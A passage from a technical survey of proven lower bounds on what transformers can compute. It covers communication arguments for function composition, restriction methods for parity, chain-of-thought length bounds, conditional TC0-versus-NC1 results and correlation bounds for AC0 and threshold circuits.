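some two tables $f$ and $f'$ produce the same message. These tables differ in at least one entry, say entry $z$. Now choose a table $g$ with $g(x) = z$. Xavier receives the same messages whether Faye holds $f$ or $f'$, so he gives the same answer in both cases, although the correct answers differ. The layer is wrong on at least one of the two prompts.

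The argument hardly depends on the table $g$. Even if Grace told Xavier the value of $g(x)$, he would still lack the entry of $f$ that he needs. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument covers a one-step lookup, where the prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", provided the layer must answer at the last token.

### From what table length the bound applies

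A table of 1,000 entries holds $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9{,}966$ bits. A layer with 4 heads, $d = 64$ and 16-bit numbers passes on $4 \times 65 \times 16 = 4{,}160$ bits. This is less than half of what the table holds, so the layer must get some prompt with such tables wrong.

In the paper's definitions and the proof's bit count, $d$ is the number of values that one head outputs. However, $d$ is called the embedding dimension in the theorem, which normally means the length of the whole list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. The definitions use a capital $D$ for that length. In a layer with 128 heads of 128 numbers each, the whole list would usually have 16,384 numbers. Using 16,384 instead of 128 for $d$ would raise the required table length from about 18,600 entries to about 1.6 million.

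| Heads | $d$ | Bits passed on, at 16 bits per number | Table length from which the layer must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4,160 | 469 |
| 32 | 128 | 66,048 | 5,335 |
| 128 | 128 | 264,192 | 18,625 |

The sizes of the two larger layers are assumed, not taken from a particular model. For the largest layer, the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 37,000 sentences, or nearly twice that many if the hardware keeps the sums at 32 bits. Peng and colleagues also give a few examples of language models failing at composition with far smaller tables, but the theorem does not explain those failures because the models had many layers.

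Even so, the proof is unusually specific about the failure. It gives an explicit starting length, with no unknown constants, and shows that failures exist for every starting point $x$. It is less helpful for finding a bad prompt. It guarantees that two tables share a message, but with 4,160-bit messages a search is certain to find such a pair only after trying $2^{4160} + 1$ tables. In practice the search may be much easier, because the proof allows Faye to use any code, whereas an attention head can only send a weighted sum, which is a poor way to encode a table.

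The argument so far also guarantees very few errors. For each $x$ there is one pair of tables $f$ and $f'$, and for every $g$ with $g(x) = z$ at least one of the two prompts goes wrong. That makes at least $n^n$ wrong prompts out of $n^{2n+1}$, which for $n = 1{,}000$ is a share of $10^{-3003}$. (A refinement in the next section gives a share that matters.)

### Numbers with unlimited digits

If the numbers inside the layer had unlimited digits, one number could encode the whole table, so counting bits would not prove a lower bound. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, instead uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a model can label in every possible way.

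The input list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ represents a function $\phi$ with $\phi(i) = a_i$, and the task is to say whether $\phi(\phi(1)) = 1$. The proof needs only lists whose first entry is between 2 and $n$ and whose other entries are all 1 or 2. The correct answer is yes exactly when the entry at position $a_1$ is 1. As before, the output of the attention head is a ratio of sums, and the entries after the first affect it only through $d + 1$ real numbers. We can treat these numbers as adjustable parameters and $a_1$ as the input. The rest of the list can encode any pattern of yes and no over the $n - 1$ possible values of $a_1$, so a layer that is always right has a VC dimension of at least $n - 1$. But by a theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, a formula with few parameters and few arithmetic steps has a small VC dimension. So either the embedding dimension or the size of the small network that processes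 the head's output must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$.

The condition on the output network is necessary, because with unlimited digits the head can pack the entire input into one number, and a large enough network can unpack it and compute anything. Some tasks also become easy. To check whether a string is a palindrome, the head can compute

$$(a_1 - b_1) + 10^{-1}(a_2 - b_2) + 10^{-2}(a_3 - b_3) + \dots,$$

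where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $i$-th bits from the front and from the back. The sum is zero only for palindromes, so a layer of constant size is always right. With limited precision, the communication argument shows that a small layer cannot do it. The worst-case bound for palindromes is therefore a bound on digits, while the one for composition reflects a limit that more digits do not remove.

Kozachinskiy's proof shows that a layer that is too small errs on some list for some value of $a_1$, but it does not identify the list. It also does not give the list length above which this must happen, because the result describes only a rate of growth.

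### Several layers

A second layer makes the original composition task easy. If each table entry is a single token, the first layer can bring "Helen" to the position of "John", and the second can use it to look up "doctor". Proving a lower bound for more layers requires a harder task and a way to track information from layer to layer. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) introduce both and use them to prove the first lower bound for multi-layer transformers that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions.

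Their task uses $L$ tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$, a starting value $z_0$ and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The first step gives $i_1 = z_1(z_0)$, and each later step combines the previous result with one part of the query:

$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell).$$

The answer is $i_L$. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, starting with $z_L$, by far the longest, and ends with the query.

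The proof concerns decoders, transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Most large language models today are decoders. In a decoder, the tokens that describe the tables receive no information about the query. If they did, the model could combine neighbouring tables in advance and shorten the chain of lookups. In an encoder, where every token can attend to every other, the number of layers needed grows only with $\log L$.

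As before, each part of the prompt belongs to a different person, and each layer is one round of messages. A part can receive about $2Hdp$ bits per token from each earlier part, so the short parts near the end receive little information about the long tables at the beginning. The proof goes through the layers one by one, keeping a large set of possible contents for the long tables that all produce the same messages to the later parts. Each layer shrinks this set, but the tables are so long that many possibilities remain. After $L$ layers, the last token has received identical information for many versions of $z_L$. Varying the query and the contents of the shorter tables changes which entry of $z_L$ is needed, and this reaches so many entries that two of these versions must differ in one of them. The model gives the same answer for both versions although the correct answers differ, so it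 is wrong on at least one.

An $L$-layer decoder therefore fails whenever

$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n \geq (Hdp)^{16^L},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens. With 4 heads, $d = 64$ and 16-bit numbers, $Hdp$ is 4,096. The bound then starts at about $10^{58}$ tokens for one layer, $10^{925}$ for two and $10^{14796}$ for three. No prompt will ever be that long, so the theorem places no limit on any particular model that someone might build.

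The result is useful for comparing rates of growth. For any fixed $L$, a decoder with $L$ layers needs a width that grows like some power of $n$, while a power of $\log n$ is enough for a decoder with $L + 1$ layers, or for a single layer that writes a chain of thought of $L$ steps. Before this result, proving such a benefit of chain of thought required unproved assumptions.

In the preprint *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extend the bound to models that replace most full attention layers with linear ones, which need less computation. A linear layer processes the input from left to right and keeps a fixed-size summary of it. Ye, He and colleagues show that $L - 1$ full attention layers cannot do the $L$-step task, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each of them, unless the width grows like a power of $n$. For $L = 2$,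 that means one full layer followed by 4,096 linear ones. The bound applies only from an even greater input length, with $2^{4L+2}$ in the exponent instead of $2^{4L}$, and they note that the practical meaning of the result still needs testing.

Almost all known lower bounds on the width of transformers come from communication arguments of this kind, according to another preprint, *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026).

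### Fixing part of the input

One way to prove this is the method of restrictions. A restriction fixes some input bits and leaves the others free. If the model's output then does not depend on some free bit but the correct answer does, the model must be wrong on some input. Furst, Saxe and Sipser used this method in the 1980s to show that parity is not in AC0. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) adapted it to prove the first lower bounds for transformers.

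Hahn's strongest results are for hard attention, where each head reads only its highest-scoring position. This is an idealisation, though studies of trained models have found that many heads concentrate on a few positions.

A transformer can check whether a string consists only of ones by using a single head that scores zeros above ones, so that it reads a zero if the string contains any. Every bit can affect the answer, but once one bit is set to 0, the answer is fixed and the other bits no longer matter. Hahn proves that every hard-attention transformer can be made to ignore input bits in a similar way. For any fraction $C$ below 1, we can fix some bits of a length-$n$ input so that at least $Cn$ bits stay free but the output depends on at most $c$ of them, where $c$ does not grow with $n$.

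Parity depends on every free bit. Once the string is long enough to have more than $c$ free bits, at least one of them has no effect on the model's output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the model's answer. All strings that agree with the restriction fall into pairs that differ only in this bit, and the model is wrong on exactly one string in each pair.

Constructing the restriction takes several steps:

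1. For each head in the first layer, rank the positions by the highest score that each could reach.
2. Fix bits so that at least one position near the top of the ranking does reach its highest score. The head can then never read a position further down, so only a bounded number of positions still matter to it.
3. Do this for all heads at once without using up too many bits. This is possible because one fixed bit can serve many heads.
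4. Every output of the first layer now depends on a bounded number of input bits. Remove the layer, treat its outputs as the new inputs, and repeat.

For the third step, Hahn chooses the restriction at random and applies the Lovász local lemma. By this lemma, if each of many unwanted events is unlikely enough and depends on only a few of the others, there is a positive chance that none happens. This proves that a suitable restriction exists without identifying one. Anyone who had such a restriction could easily produce an error by flipping a bit that no longer matters.

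The proof places no limit on the precision of the numbers or on the computations between attention layers. The method fails for tasks where a few symbols can settle the answer, such as checking whether every symbol is a 1. It works for checking whether brackets match, because the brackets can still match or fail to match after most of the restriction is in place. As Kozachinskiy recounts, Hao, Angluin and Frank later showed that constant-depth transformers with hard attention can compute only functions in AC0, so the bound for parity also follows from the classical circuit results.

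The guaranteed errors are rare, and they may begin only at enormous lengths. If the theorem applied at 10,000 bits with 99% of them free, the strings that agree with the restriction would be a share of $2^{-100}$ of all strings. Half of them would be wrong, or about 4 in $10^{31}$. As for the starting length, removing a layer increases the number of relevant bits from $c$ to

$$c\,(2^c kH + 1),$$

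where $k$ is the number of top positions considered for each head. With one head and $k = 10$, this number goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The proof needs $k$ to be far larger than 10. Hahn accordingly warns that the results are not conclusive evidence of practical limitations.

For softmax attention, Hahn proves a weaker result. Changing one symbol of a long input changes the model's final internal values by at most a constant divided by $n$, where the constant depends on the parameters. A fixed model therefore assigns almost the same probabilities to a string and to its neighbour of opposite parity, so its confidence in the right answer approaches chance level as strings get longer. This does not limit accuracy, because a tiny difference in the right direction is enough for a correct answer. Chen, Peng and Wu note that two-layer softmax transformers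 can compute parity.

### How long a chain of thought must be

A hard-attention transformer can compute parity if it writes down, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This takes one extra token per bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a transformer cannot compute parity with a much shorter chain.

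A model whose heads read one position at a time can compute some functions of every bit without a chain. The all-ones task is an example, because the whole input helps to determine which position the head reads. The proof that parity needs a long chain therefore uses restrictions again. A first restriction ensures that each internal value depends on at most $c$ input positions. Each token of the chain can then be fixed by fixing at most $cHL$ further input bits, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, these further bits make up a vanishing share of the input. Fixing the whole chain also fixes the final answer, although most input bits are still free. That is impossible for parity, so the chain must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

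Amiri and colleagues study tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once. They show that each such task either is in AC0 and can be done by a hard-attention transformer without a chain of thought, or requires a chain that grows at least linearly with the input length. They also prove linear lower bounds for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a network are connected, and for each they construct a chain that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

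These bounds are worst-case, so the model must have the long chain available for at least one input of each length. The proofs give the chain's rate of growth, but with a very small constant factor. If $c$ is as large as in the two-layer example above, the proof doesn't require even one token of chain until the input has around a billion bits. Experiments suggest a much stricter limit for trained models. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with only every $k$-th step of the running parity in the chain, and the models succeeded only when $k$ was at most about 3.

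For softmax attention, the communication method gives a weaker bound that covers one layer. Peng and colleagues consider applying a function repeatedly, $f(f(\dots f(x)))$, where $f$ has a table of $n$ entries. The proof converts a layer with a chain of thought into a conversation between two people who each hold half the table and take turns, then applies a known lower bound on how many bits they must exchange. The chain must therefore have at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ steps. For the small layer with $Hdp = 4{,}096$ and a table of a million entries, the square root is about 16, and the constant in front of it is well below 1.

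### Proofs that assume TC0 and NC1 differ

Neither method can prove that softmax transformers with several layers, ordinary width and $O(\log n)$ bits per number must fail on some input of realistic length. Such transformers compute only functions in TC0, so theorists instead assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, which implies that these transformers cannot solve the hardest tasks in NC1.

One example is a compositional reasoning question about five people in a row, each with a different hat. The input describes a long series of moves, in each of which three of the people pass their hats round in a circle, and the task is to determine who ends up with which hat. Each move is trivial and there are only five hats, so the difficulty comes only from the number of moves. Every even permutation of five objects is a combination of such moves, so this is a form of the word problem of $A_5$.

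David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every other task in NC1 can be translated into it. His construction turns any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of moves, of polynomial length, in which each move depends on just one input bit. The final arrangement of the hats shows whether the circuit outputs 0 or 1. A constant-depth circuit can carry out this translation. If a family of constant-depth transformers with $O(\log n)$ bits per number answered every hat question correctly, then TC0 circuits could do everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So if the classes differ, every such family gets some hat questions wrong. A model with a chain of thought can avoid these errors by writing down the arrangement after each move.

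Peng and colleagues make a similar argument with different complexity classes. They observe that a transformer with a constant number of layers can be simulated with memory proportional to $\log n$, by recomputing earlier layers' values whenever a later layer needs them. Under standard assumptions about what so little memory allows, no such transformer can always tell whether a conclusion follows from given facts by a chain of one-step derivations, or evaluate an arbitrary circuit. The second task is at least as hard as anything in NC1, so it needs a weaker assumption. Even that assumption is unproved, and no one has ruled out that TC0 contains circuit evaluation too.

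They suggest that this largely explains why language models did badly on multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles in experiments from 2023. The explanation fails for multiplication, which is in TC0. Multiplying two numbers is a case of evaluating a circuit, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. As Amiri and colleagues stress, transformers have trouble learning some tasks that they could in principle compute, so failure in an experiment does not show that a task is outside TC0.

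A conditional proof gives the least information about the bad input. It shows only that a correct family of models would lead to an unlikely conclusion, without identifying an input that causes a failure or a length at which failures begin. A family could be correct on every input up to a million moves, or up to any other fixed length, without contradicting the assumption, so the proof implies nothing about a particular model on a text with 1,000 moves. Even at greater lengths, worst-case hardness requires only one wrong answer at each of infinitely many lengths, which need not include every length.

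### Why the assumption is hard to remove

The most direct way to remove the assumption would be to prove that TC0 circuits of moderate size cannot do the task. Theorists measure the size of these circuits by the number of wires. In a single attention layer every token can interact with every other, so simulating it takes at least on the order of $n^2$ wires. The best lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth $D$, for any explicit function, have the form

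$$n^{1 + c^{-D}}$$

for some constant $c > 1$. The exponent is only slightly above 1 and gets closer to it with every added layer of gates. Chen, Peng and Wu conclude that such bounds are too weak to rule out a constant-depth encoder of any kind. Raising the exponent to $1 + 1/D$ is itself a major open problem. The usual hard function in these results does not help either, because it is parity, which a decoder can compute with a width that grows only like a power of $\log n$.

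Encoders of modest size can simulate a class of constant-depth threshold circuits, so a proof that no such encoder can do a task also proves that no circuit in that class can. This is true even if the proof relies on some special weakness of softmax attention. Hahn pointed out, for example, that showing that softmax transformers cannot evaluate every logical formula correctly would separate a version of TC0 from NC1. A proof for encoders is therefore at least as hard to find as the circuit bounds that theorists have sought for decades.

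The multi-layer bound of Chen, Peng and Wu avoids this obstacle because it depends on the one-way flow of information in a decoder, but it covers only decoders whose width is below a tiny power of the prompt length. Every decoder in use is far wider than that at the lengths it handles, so the claim that such models must fail on long series of hat moves still depends on TC0 and NC1 being different.

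## How is it proved that a fixed-size model must fail on many inputs?

An average-case proof has to bound the accuracy of every small model on a named distribution. Such a proof also makes failures easy to find. Chen and colleagues remark that if a random input is likely to be hard, drawing random inputs is an efficient way to generate hard ones.

Theorists have proved this for a single attention layer, for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and for threshold circuits with few gates or wires.

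### Too little information about a random table

The composition task asks for $f(g(x))$. A table $f$ of 1,000 entries holds 9,966 bits, and the 4-head attention layer from the previous section passes on at most 4,160 of them, so about $2^{5806}$ tables share each message on average. That many tables can agree on at most 417 of their 1,000 entries, so wrong answers should be common.

Peng and colleagues prove that it is. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ are uniformly random, and that Faye's message about $f$ falls $R$ bits short of the $n\log_2 n$ bits in the table. Then Xavier's answer is wrong with probability at least

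$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n}.$$

For the layer above and $n = 1{,}000$, $R$ is 5,806 and the bound is about 19%.

The proof has three steps:

1. The entries of a random table are independent, so the amounts of information that the message carries about the separate entries add up to no more than its length. In the example, that is at most 4.16 bits per entry on average, and each entry contains 9.97 bits.
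2. Xavier needs the entry at position $g(x)$. Because $g$ is random and Faye's message does not depend on it, every entry of $f$ is equally likely to be the one he needs. On average he still lacks at least $R/n$ bits, or 5.81 in the example.
3. Let $\delta$ be the probability that Xavier is wrong. Telling him whether his answer is right takes $h(\delta)$ bits on average, where $h$ is the binary entropy function, and correcting a wrong answer takes at most another $\log_2 n$. So he cannot lack more than $h(\delta) + \delta\log_2 n$ bits. This is Fano's inequality, and it gives

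$$h(\delta) + \delta\log_2 n \;\geq\; \frac{R}{n}.$$

Peng and colleagues simplify this inequality to the formula in their lemma, which gives a considerably weaker bound. Solving the inequality numerically for a table of 1,000 entries gives an error of at least 48%, whereas the simplified formula never gives a bound above one third, however long the table is.

They remark that the lemma is still optimal up to a constant factor, because a simple strategy comes within a factor of about three of its bound. Faye sends the first entries of her table in full, and 4,160 bits are enough for 417 of them. Xavier is right whenever $g(x)$ is one of those entries and has to guess otherwise, so he is wrong about 58% of the time. The table below gives all three figures for a message of 4,160 bits.

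| Entries in each table | Least error by the lemma | Least error by Fano's inequality | Error when Faye sends the first entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 95% | 97% |

A code that spreads its information over all the entries would do slightly better than one that sends only the first entries. The best scheme also spreads its information this way when a model stores a random function with $k$ possible answers, and the counting bound for that case has the same form as Fano's inequality. This does not establish whether an attention head could produce such a code.

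The bound holds for every setting of the layer's parameters, including any learned by training on exactly these random tables. Like the worst-case version, it applies to only one layer.

### Why parity allows no partial credit

For parity, average-case proofs compare the model with a decision tree. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, choosing each bit based on the bits it has read so far, until it gives an answer. Its depth is the largest number of bits it reads on any input.

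A decision tree that computes the parity of $n$ bits with depth less than $n$ leaves at least one bit unread on every path. As in Hahn's proof, flipping an unread bit changes the correct answer but not the tree's output, so the tree is right on exactly half of all strings.

A tree that reads 9,999 of 10,000 bits is therefore no better than a coin toss. For majority, by contrast, a tree that reads all but one of 10,001 bits has an error rate of only about 0.4%. It can determine the majority unless the bits it has read split evenly, and even then it is right half the time.

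A decision tree of depth less than $n$ computes the parity of $n$ bits correctly on exactly half of all inputs. An AC0 circuit may not be equivalent to such a tree on the full input, but once a random process has fixed most of the bits, it is usually equivalent to a tree whose depth is less than the number of bits left.

### How random restrictions simplify a circuit

An average-case proof uses a random restriction, whereas the worst-case proof for hard attention used one chosen to suit the model. We leave each bit free independently with probability $p$ and set every other bit by a fair coin toss. If we then set the free bits by fair coin tosses too, we get a uniformly random string. A circuit's accuracy on uniformly random strings is therefore its average accuracy over these random restrictions.

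Under any restriction, parity remains the parity of the free bits, or its opposite. What happens to the circuit is the subject of the switching lemma, which Håstad (2014), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, restates from his work of the 1980s. Take an AND of any number of ORs, each of which reads at most $t$ bits. After a random restriction, the probability that the resulting function needs a decision tree of depth $s$ or more is at most

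$$(5pt)^s.$$

The number of ORs does not appear in the formula because later ORs matter only if the tree for the restricted circuit reaches them. The tree goes through the ORs in order and skips every one that a fixed bit has already made true. If $p$ is small compared with $1/t$, the first OR that it does not skip probably contains no free bits. In that case the OR is false, so the whole AND is false, and the tree can stop without reading anything. Otherwise the tree reads the free bits in that OR and continues. Each further bit that it has to read multiplies the probability of the event by a factor of order $pt$.

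For example, if $n = 10{,}000$, $t = 10$ and $p = 1/100$, then $5pt = 1/2$. About 100 bits stay free, and the chance that fewer than 50 do is about 1 in 100 million. The chance that the circuit still needs a tree of depth 50 or more is at most $2^{-50}$. If neither happens, the tree's depth is less than the number of free bits, and the circuit's accuracy is exactly one half. So when an AND of any number of ORs, each of 10 bits, computes the parity of 10,000 bits, its accuracy exceeds one half by less than 1 in 100 million.

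### Circuits with more layers

A deeper circuit alternates layers of ANDs and ORs. A shallow decision tree can be written either as an AND of small ORs or as an OR of small ANDs, so after a random restriction we can rewrite the bottom two layers from one form to the other. The second layer then has the same type of gate as the third, and the two layers merge, reducing the depth by one. Repeating this leaves a circuit of depth 2, to which the argument above applies.

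Early versions of this proof gave a weaker bound on accuracy than they might have. A circuit has many subcircuits of depth 2, and the proof needed all of them to simplify at once. If even one didn't, the proof assumed that the circuit was right on every input consistent with that restriction. In his 2014 version, Håstad instead reads the free bits that keep a subcircuit complicated, then continues the argument. Let $S$ be the number of subcircuits. He shows that the probability of having to read $m$ or more bits before every subcircuit has a decision tree of depth about $\log_2 S$ is at most $S(24pt)^m$. This probability is extremely small because $m$ can be a fixed fraction of all the free bits.

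The result is a bound on the accuracy of every circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth $d$ and size $S$:

$$\Pr_x[C(x) = \mathrm{parity}(x)] \;\leq\; \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot 2^{-c_d\, n/(\log_2 S)^{d-1}}.$$

Here $x$ is a uniformly random string of $n$ bits and $c_d$ is a positive constant that depends only on the depth. For a circuit of polynomial size, $\log_2 S$ grows only like $\log n$, so the advantage over guessing shrinks almost exponentially in $n$.

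Impagliazzo, Matthews and Paturi (2011), in *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC0*, independently reached a similar bound while looking for a fast way to decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Their algorithm divides all $2^n$ strings into regions by fixing some of the bits, so that the circuit's output is constant on each region. If a region has at least one free bit, exactly half of its strings have odd parity, so the constant output is right on exactly half of the region. The circuit can do better than this only on regions that consist of a single string. Its correlation with parity is therefore at most the number of regions divided by $2^n$, so a division into few regions also proves that the circuit fails. When the number of gates is proportional to $n$, their bound is stronger than Håstad's, and the correlation shrinks exponentially in $n$ at any fixed depth.

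Håstad's bound for parity is tight up to constants, because he gives circuits that match it. Each circuit divides the input into $g$ groups, computes the parity of each group exactly, and uses a final OR gate to output "odd" if any group is odd. If the whole string is odd, at least one group is odd and the circuit is right. If the whole string is even, the circuit is right only when every group is even. Its accuracy is therefore $\frac12 + 2^{-g}$. A circuit of depth $d$ and size about $2^s$ can handle groups of $s^{d-1}$ bits, so $g$ is about $n/s^{d-1}$, which matches the bound.

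The same construction shows at what size parity becomes feasible. Once $s$ reaches $n^{1/(d-1)}$, a single group contains the whole input and the circuit is exact. If the exponent is only slightly smaller, there are a few dozen groups and the circuit is hardly better than random guessing. Allowing errors therefore reduces the size AC0 circuits need for parity very little. By contrast, the depth-2 threshold circuit that counts ones could lose most of its gates and still be almost always right.

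Other functions may be slightly harder than parity. An unreviewed preprint, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), constructs a function whose correlation bound has an exponent larger by a factor of $\log\log S$. For circuits of depth 3 and size $2^{n^{2/5}}$, this lowers the bound from order $2^{-n^{1/5}}$ to order $2^{-n^{1/5}\log n}$, up to constants in the exponent. The preprint also claims a worst-case lower bound of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n\log n})}$ gates at depth 3. The best such bound that Impagliazzo and colleagues knew of for any function in 2011 was $2^{1.282\sqrt n}$.

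### What the parity bound means for transformers

With constant precision, one pass of a transformer is an AC0 circuit, a result that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), a preprint, credits to London and Kanade for softmax attention. He and colleagues combine this kind of result with Håstad's bound. For a transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers, the accuracy on uniformly random strings is at most

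$$\frac12 + 2^{-n/\mathrm{polylog}(n)},$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(n)$ stands for some power of $\log n$. The bound needs no unproved assumption. Training cannot get around it, and neither can random choices inside the model, because the accuracy of a randomised circuit is an average over deterministic ones. Running the model a constant number of times does not help either.

The bound does not apply to transformers with $O(\log n)$ bits per number, because TC0 circuits can count and so compute parity. He et al. therefore use the word problem of $A_5$ for these models, and their average-case bound depends on an unproved assumption.

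Constant precision alone does not necessarily stop a model from counting at realistic input lengths, since a 16-bit number can hold the count of ones in a 10,000-bit string.

Kumar (2023), in *Tight Correlation Bounds for Circuits Between AC0 and TC0*, examines what a limited ability to count is worth. He allows any gate whose output is constant on all inputs with at least $k$ ones, or on all inputs with at least $k$ zeros. With $k = 1$ this includes AND and OR, and a larger $k$ lets a gate count further before it loses track. For a circuit of $m$ such gates, the correlation with parity is at most

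$$2^{-\Omega_d\left(n/(k + \log m)^{d-1}\right) + k}.$$

When $k$ is at most about $\log m$, the extra gates do not help with parity. Parity still takes exponentially many gates when $k$ is a small enough fraction of $n^{1/d}$. But at $k = n^{1/d}$, one gate can compute the parity of $n^{1/d}$ bits, and a tree of such gates can compute the parity of the whole string. For 10,000 bits and depth 2, the tree has 100 gates that read 100 bits each and one more gate that combines their answers.

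### How late the bound begins

Håstad does not give a value for $c_d$, and the formula is very sensitive to depth. If $c_d$ were 1, the exponent for a circuit of depth 3 with $n^2$ gates and 10,000 input bits would be about 14, and the accuracy could exceed one half by only about 3 in 100,000. At depth 4, the exponent would be 0.53, which would allow an accuracy of up to 85%. At depth 10, the input would need around $10^{19}$ bits before the exponent reached 1.

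The true constant in the proof is much smaller than 1. In each round after the first, the restriction leaves about one in every $48(1 + \log_2 S)$ bits free. With $n = 10{,}000$ bits and $S = n^2$ gates, a single such round leaves 7 or 8 bits free. The standard simulation with threshold gates turns a 32-layer transformer into a circuit several hundred gates deep, and there is no reason to expect a simulation with AND, OR and NOT gates to be much shallower.

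Worst-case bounds for parity show how much a constant in an exponent can matter. The general proof in *Separating Circuits* gives a lower bound of about $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}/10}$ gates for an exact circuit of depth $d$. At depth 3 and 10,000 bits, that is 1,024 gates. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite a special argument for depth 3 that gives a tight bound of order $n^{1/4}\,2^{\sqrt n}$, or about $10 \times 2^{100}$. The general bound has the right form but is far too low to be useful at this length.

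### Threshold circuits with few gates

Decision trees are less useful for threshold circuits, because a restricted threshold gate may still depend on every free bit. Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that the restricted gate becomes nearly constant. If a majority gate reads $n$ random bits and a share $p$ of them are left free, the fixed bits typically put the count of ones about $\sqrt n$ away from the halfway point, while the free bits can typically move it by only about $\sqrt{pn}$. So the fixed bits already settle the gate's output in all but a fraction of order $\sqrt p$ of cases. Peres proved that the same holds for threshold gates with any weights.

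The proof replaces each gate in the first layer with the value it now almost always outputs. This changes the circuit's output on a few inputs, which is acceptable because accuracy is averaged over inputs. If the circuit has $k$ gates, the total error from these replacements is at most order $k\sqrt p$. Each round of replacements removes one layer, and the proof repeats this until the whole circuit is nearly constant. Parity still equals 1 on exactly half of the settings of the bits that remain free.

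For a circuit of depth $d$, this shows that the correlation with parity approaches zero unless the number of gates is at least of order

$$n^{1/(2(d-1))}.$$

Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath had already built circuits of about this size that are right on any desired share of inputs below 100%. They also proved that exact circuits of majority gates need on the order of $n^{1/(d-1)}$ gates, up to logarithmic factors. This is about the square of the number that is enough to be right on nearly all inputs. For 10,000 bits and depth 3, an exact circuit needs on the order of 100 gates, while on the order of 10 are enough for one that is nearly always right.

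### Threshold circuits with few wires

These bounds apply only to circuits with far fewer gates than input bits. To cover larger circuits, Chen and colleagues count wires instead of gates. For each depth $d$, they show that there is a constant $\varepsilon_d > 0$ such that every threshold circuit of that depth with at most $n^{1+\varepsilon_d}$ wires has correlation at most order $n^{-\varepsilon_d}$ with parity. Before this, only worst-case bounds were known for threshold circuits with more than a linear number of wires.

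A circuit with that many wires may have more gates than input bits, so replacing every gate with a constant would add more error than the proof allows. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpen Peres's result by showing that, after a random restriction, most gates are exponentially close to constant, not just nearly constant. Replacing all of those gates adds almost no error. For the few remaining gates, the proof fixes every bit that they read. Because the circuit has few wires, these gates read only a small part of the free bits, and enough remain for the next round.

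The correlation in this theorem shrinks far more slowly than the one for AC0, and this is unavoidable for parity. A single majority gate on 10,001 bits agrees with parity, or with its opposite, on about 50.4% of strings. On $n$ bits, the gate's correlation with parity is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so no proof could show an exponentially small correlation for circuits that contain such gates.

To show that the correlation is exponentially small, Chen and colleagues use another task, the generalised Andreev function. Its input has two parts. An error-correcting code expands the first part into a very long list of bits, and the second part determines which of those bits is the answer. If the first part is random, the list has no description much shorter than that part. A small circuit that predicted the listed bits better than chance would provide such a description, so it cannot exist. This adapts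 the counting argument for random functions by making the hard function part of the input, which makes the task explicit.

### The distance to polynomial size

The wire bound is barely above linear. In the proof, $\varepsilon_d = B^{-(2d-1)}$ for some constant $B$ greater than 2. Even if $B$ were 2, the theorem would cover depth-3 circuits on 10,000 bits only up to about 13,300 wires. At depth 10, $n^{1+\varepsilon_d}$ would exceed 10,000 by less than one wire. An attention layer that compares all pairs among 10,000 tokens makes 100 million comparisons.

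A sharper analysis of parity would not close this gap, because circuits of depth $d$ with $n^{1+2^{-\Omega(d)}}$ wires compute parity exactly. The bound covers much larger circuits only at depth 2. Chen and colleagues show that depth-2 circuits with noticeably fewer than $n^{1.5}$ wires have almost no correlation with parity, and about $n^{1.5}$ wires are enough to compute it correctly on nearly all inputs.

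Some results allow circuits of more than polynomial size but limit the number of threshold gates. Chen and colleagues prove that parity has a correlation of at most $n^{-\Omega(1)}$ with constant-depth AND/OR circuits that contain up to $n^\gamma$ threshold gates, for a small constant $\gamma$ that depends on the depth. Kumar reports a stronger bound for another explicit function, whose correlation with such circuits is exponentially small even when they contain up to $n^{0.249}$ threshold gates. At 10,000 bits, $n^{0.249}$ is about 10 gates. A transformer would quickly exceed this limit because it computes a weighted average at every position in every attention head.

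No one has proved an unconditional average-case bound for any explicit task in NC1 against threshold circuits of arbitrary polynomial size. Such a bound would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ, but so would a much weaker one. Kumar cites Chen and Tell's result that slightly improving the exponent in the known worst-case wire bounds for certain of the hardest tasks in NC1 would give bounds for every polynomial size. The known bounds are just above $n$ wires, so raising the exponent slightly is about as hard as proving a bound of $n^{100}$ wires.

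### What the choice of distribution does in the proof

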